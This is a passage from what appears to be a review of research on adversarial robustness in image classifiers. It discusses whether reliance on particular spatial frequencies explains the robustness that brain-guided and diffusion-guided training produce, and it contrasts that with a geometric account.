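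Shao and colleagues trained one set of networks on images that kept the human channel and another on images that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more sets used the blur settings of Li and colleagues and of Jang and Tong, which define a wider low band that partly overlaps the human channel. In most conditions, the scrambled images made up 30% of the training set for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five networks per condition, attacked each one with PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and summarised the results as the area under the accuracy curve.

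In each case, the training increased the energy of the PGD spectra in the targeted band, as intended. Networks with a bias towards the human channel were less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. Networks with a low-frequency bias were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. When Shao and colleagues combined the two biases, the spectra looked more like those of the brain-guided networks, but robustness was still below the baseline.

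The printed formula for the human-channel mask centres it at 4.5 octaves. Taken literally, that is 22.6 cycles per image, which is below the channel. But Subramanian and colleagues count octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles, in the middle of the channel. The networks' reliance did rise in the targeted band, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

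Shao and colleagues also tested whether networks need the human channel by scrambling only that octave in the training images. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Training on filtered images instead of scrambled ones shifted the networks' reliance on frequencies less precisely, and robustness didn't improve even with a low-frequency bias.

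Brain guidance shifted the spectra only slightly but clearly improved robustness, while scrambling shifted them far more and improved robustness little or not at all. If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause of robustness, the larger shift should have improved it at least as much. Shao and colleagues conclude that low frequencies may contribute a little, and that the change in reliance is mostly a consequence of learning more brain-like representations.

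### What might explain the robustness instead

Shao and colleagues favour a geometric explanation instead. Each object produces a cloud of representations as its position, size and lighting change. On this account, the later stages of the visual system make each cloud compact and easy to separate from the others with a flat boundary. Through these stages, features that differ between objects but stay stable for any one object, such as its coarse shape, become more important. A network trained to match these stages would then come to rely on certain frequencies, but they would not be the reason for its robustness.

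Their earlier work gives some support for this. It found more compact and more separable categories in the brain-guided networks, and reproduced much of the pattern of robustness by giving networks only the coarse geometry of human representations. In the 2026 study they compared the distances between 1,000 images in each network with the distances in V1, V4 (an intermediate region) and TO. The networks with a frequency bias were hardly closer to the brain than ordinary ones. Only a strong bias based on mixed blur modestly increased the similarity, in V1 and V4, and by far less than brain guidance did. They conclude that frequency training directs a network to certain frequencies but doesn't teach it what to extract from them.

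This evidence shows that geometry correlates with robustness in the guided networks, just as the evidence before the scrambling experiment showed that frequency reliance did. The geometric account still needs a test as direct as that experiment, in which researchers change the geometry and hold frequency reliance fixed.

The first-order argument offers a simpler explanation for the negative result on the human channel. Natural images have less energy at 28–56 cycles than at lower frequencies, and a network that relies on fainter patterns has a larger gradient, which makes attacks more effective. The study's spectra show how the energy divides among the frequency bands but not how large the gradient is, so they can't confirm this.

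### Diffusion features in adversarial training

A second study from 2026, by Huang, Chen and Lin, improved robustness with a different kind of guidance and measured how the input gradient changed. During adversarial training, an extra loss term pushes the classifier's features for an attacked image toward the internal features that a frozen diffusion model computes from the same image without the attack. The classifiers also trained on large numbers of images generated by diffusion models. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

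| Dataset, budget and network | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide ResNet | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ViT-B/2 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ConvNeXt-B | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ViT-B/16 | 54.9 | 55.5 |

The gains of 0.6 to 2.1 points are about as large as those Bu and colleagues reported, but the networks were much stronger to begin with, and clean accuracy also rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

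On CIFAR-10, the method made the input gradient smaller overall, especially at low frequencies, where the gradient of an adversarially trained network is concentrated. The network became more robust while its sensitivity to low frequencies fell. This fits well with the view that the length of the gradient matters most, but it doesn't fit the idea that networks need to rely more on low frequencies.

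In a control experiment, Huang, Chen and Lin trained the same part of the diffusion model's design to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. When they used its features as the target, AutoAttack accuracy was 62.6%, lower than with no target, and the classifier became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. This result fits the frequency view, but changing the target changes everything the classifier learns from it, so the higher sensitivity could be a symptom of poorer features. As with brain guidance, frequency and robustness changed together, and the study didn't vary frequency alone.

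### How far the scrambling experiment settles the question

The result on the human channel is the best supported. The bias changed which frequencies the networks relied on, as intended, but robustness fell. A stronger bias lowered it further, and adding low frequencies didn't reverse the effect. For networks like these, the correlation of 0.98 doesn't indicate that using the band makes a network robust.

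The result on low frequencies is weaker because it covers only one way of producing the bias, training on scrambled images. Scrambling changes what the whole network learns from, but Shao and colleagues point out that neurons in the brain have very different frequency preferences even within one region. These preferences may come partly from the brain's wiring, in which case a network might need a different design rather than different training images. A bias produced by scrambling could also differ from an equally large bias produced another way, since two networks can have the same spectrum and respond to different patterns.

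Other methods and datasets give different results. The low-pass penalty that Bernhard and colleagues tested worked on SVHN and failed on CIFAR-10, so results from an experiment on 50 ImageNet categories may not hold for every dataset. They also may not hold for transformers, many of which already rely more on low frequencies. Still, the negative results agree with those of Caro and colleagues, who found that attacks at 8/255 almost always succeeded against every design they tried, wherever the perturbations lay in the spectrum.

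Another limitation is that Shao and colleagues used only PGD. Networks without adversarial training usually have little accuracy left beyond the smallest budgets, so the area under the curve mostly reflects performance under small perturbations. AutoAttack could further reduce the small gains from a low-frequency bias. It would be less likely to improve the results for the human-channel networks, since a stronger attack can't make a network look more robust.

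None of the experiments removed the frequency shift from a network that training had made robust. Shao and colleagues added the shift to ordinary networks, which tests whether it is sufficient for robustness. To test whether it is necessary, one could repeat the brain guidance with a penalty, like the one Krishnamachari and colleagues designed, that keeps the gradient's spectrum the same as in the unguided network. If the guided networks lost their advantage, frequency reliance would be part of how guidance works, even though it achieves little by itself.
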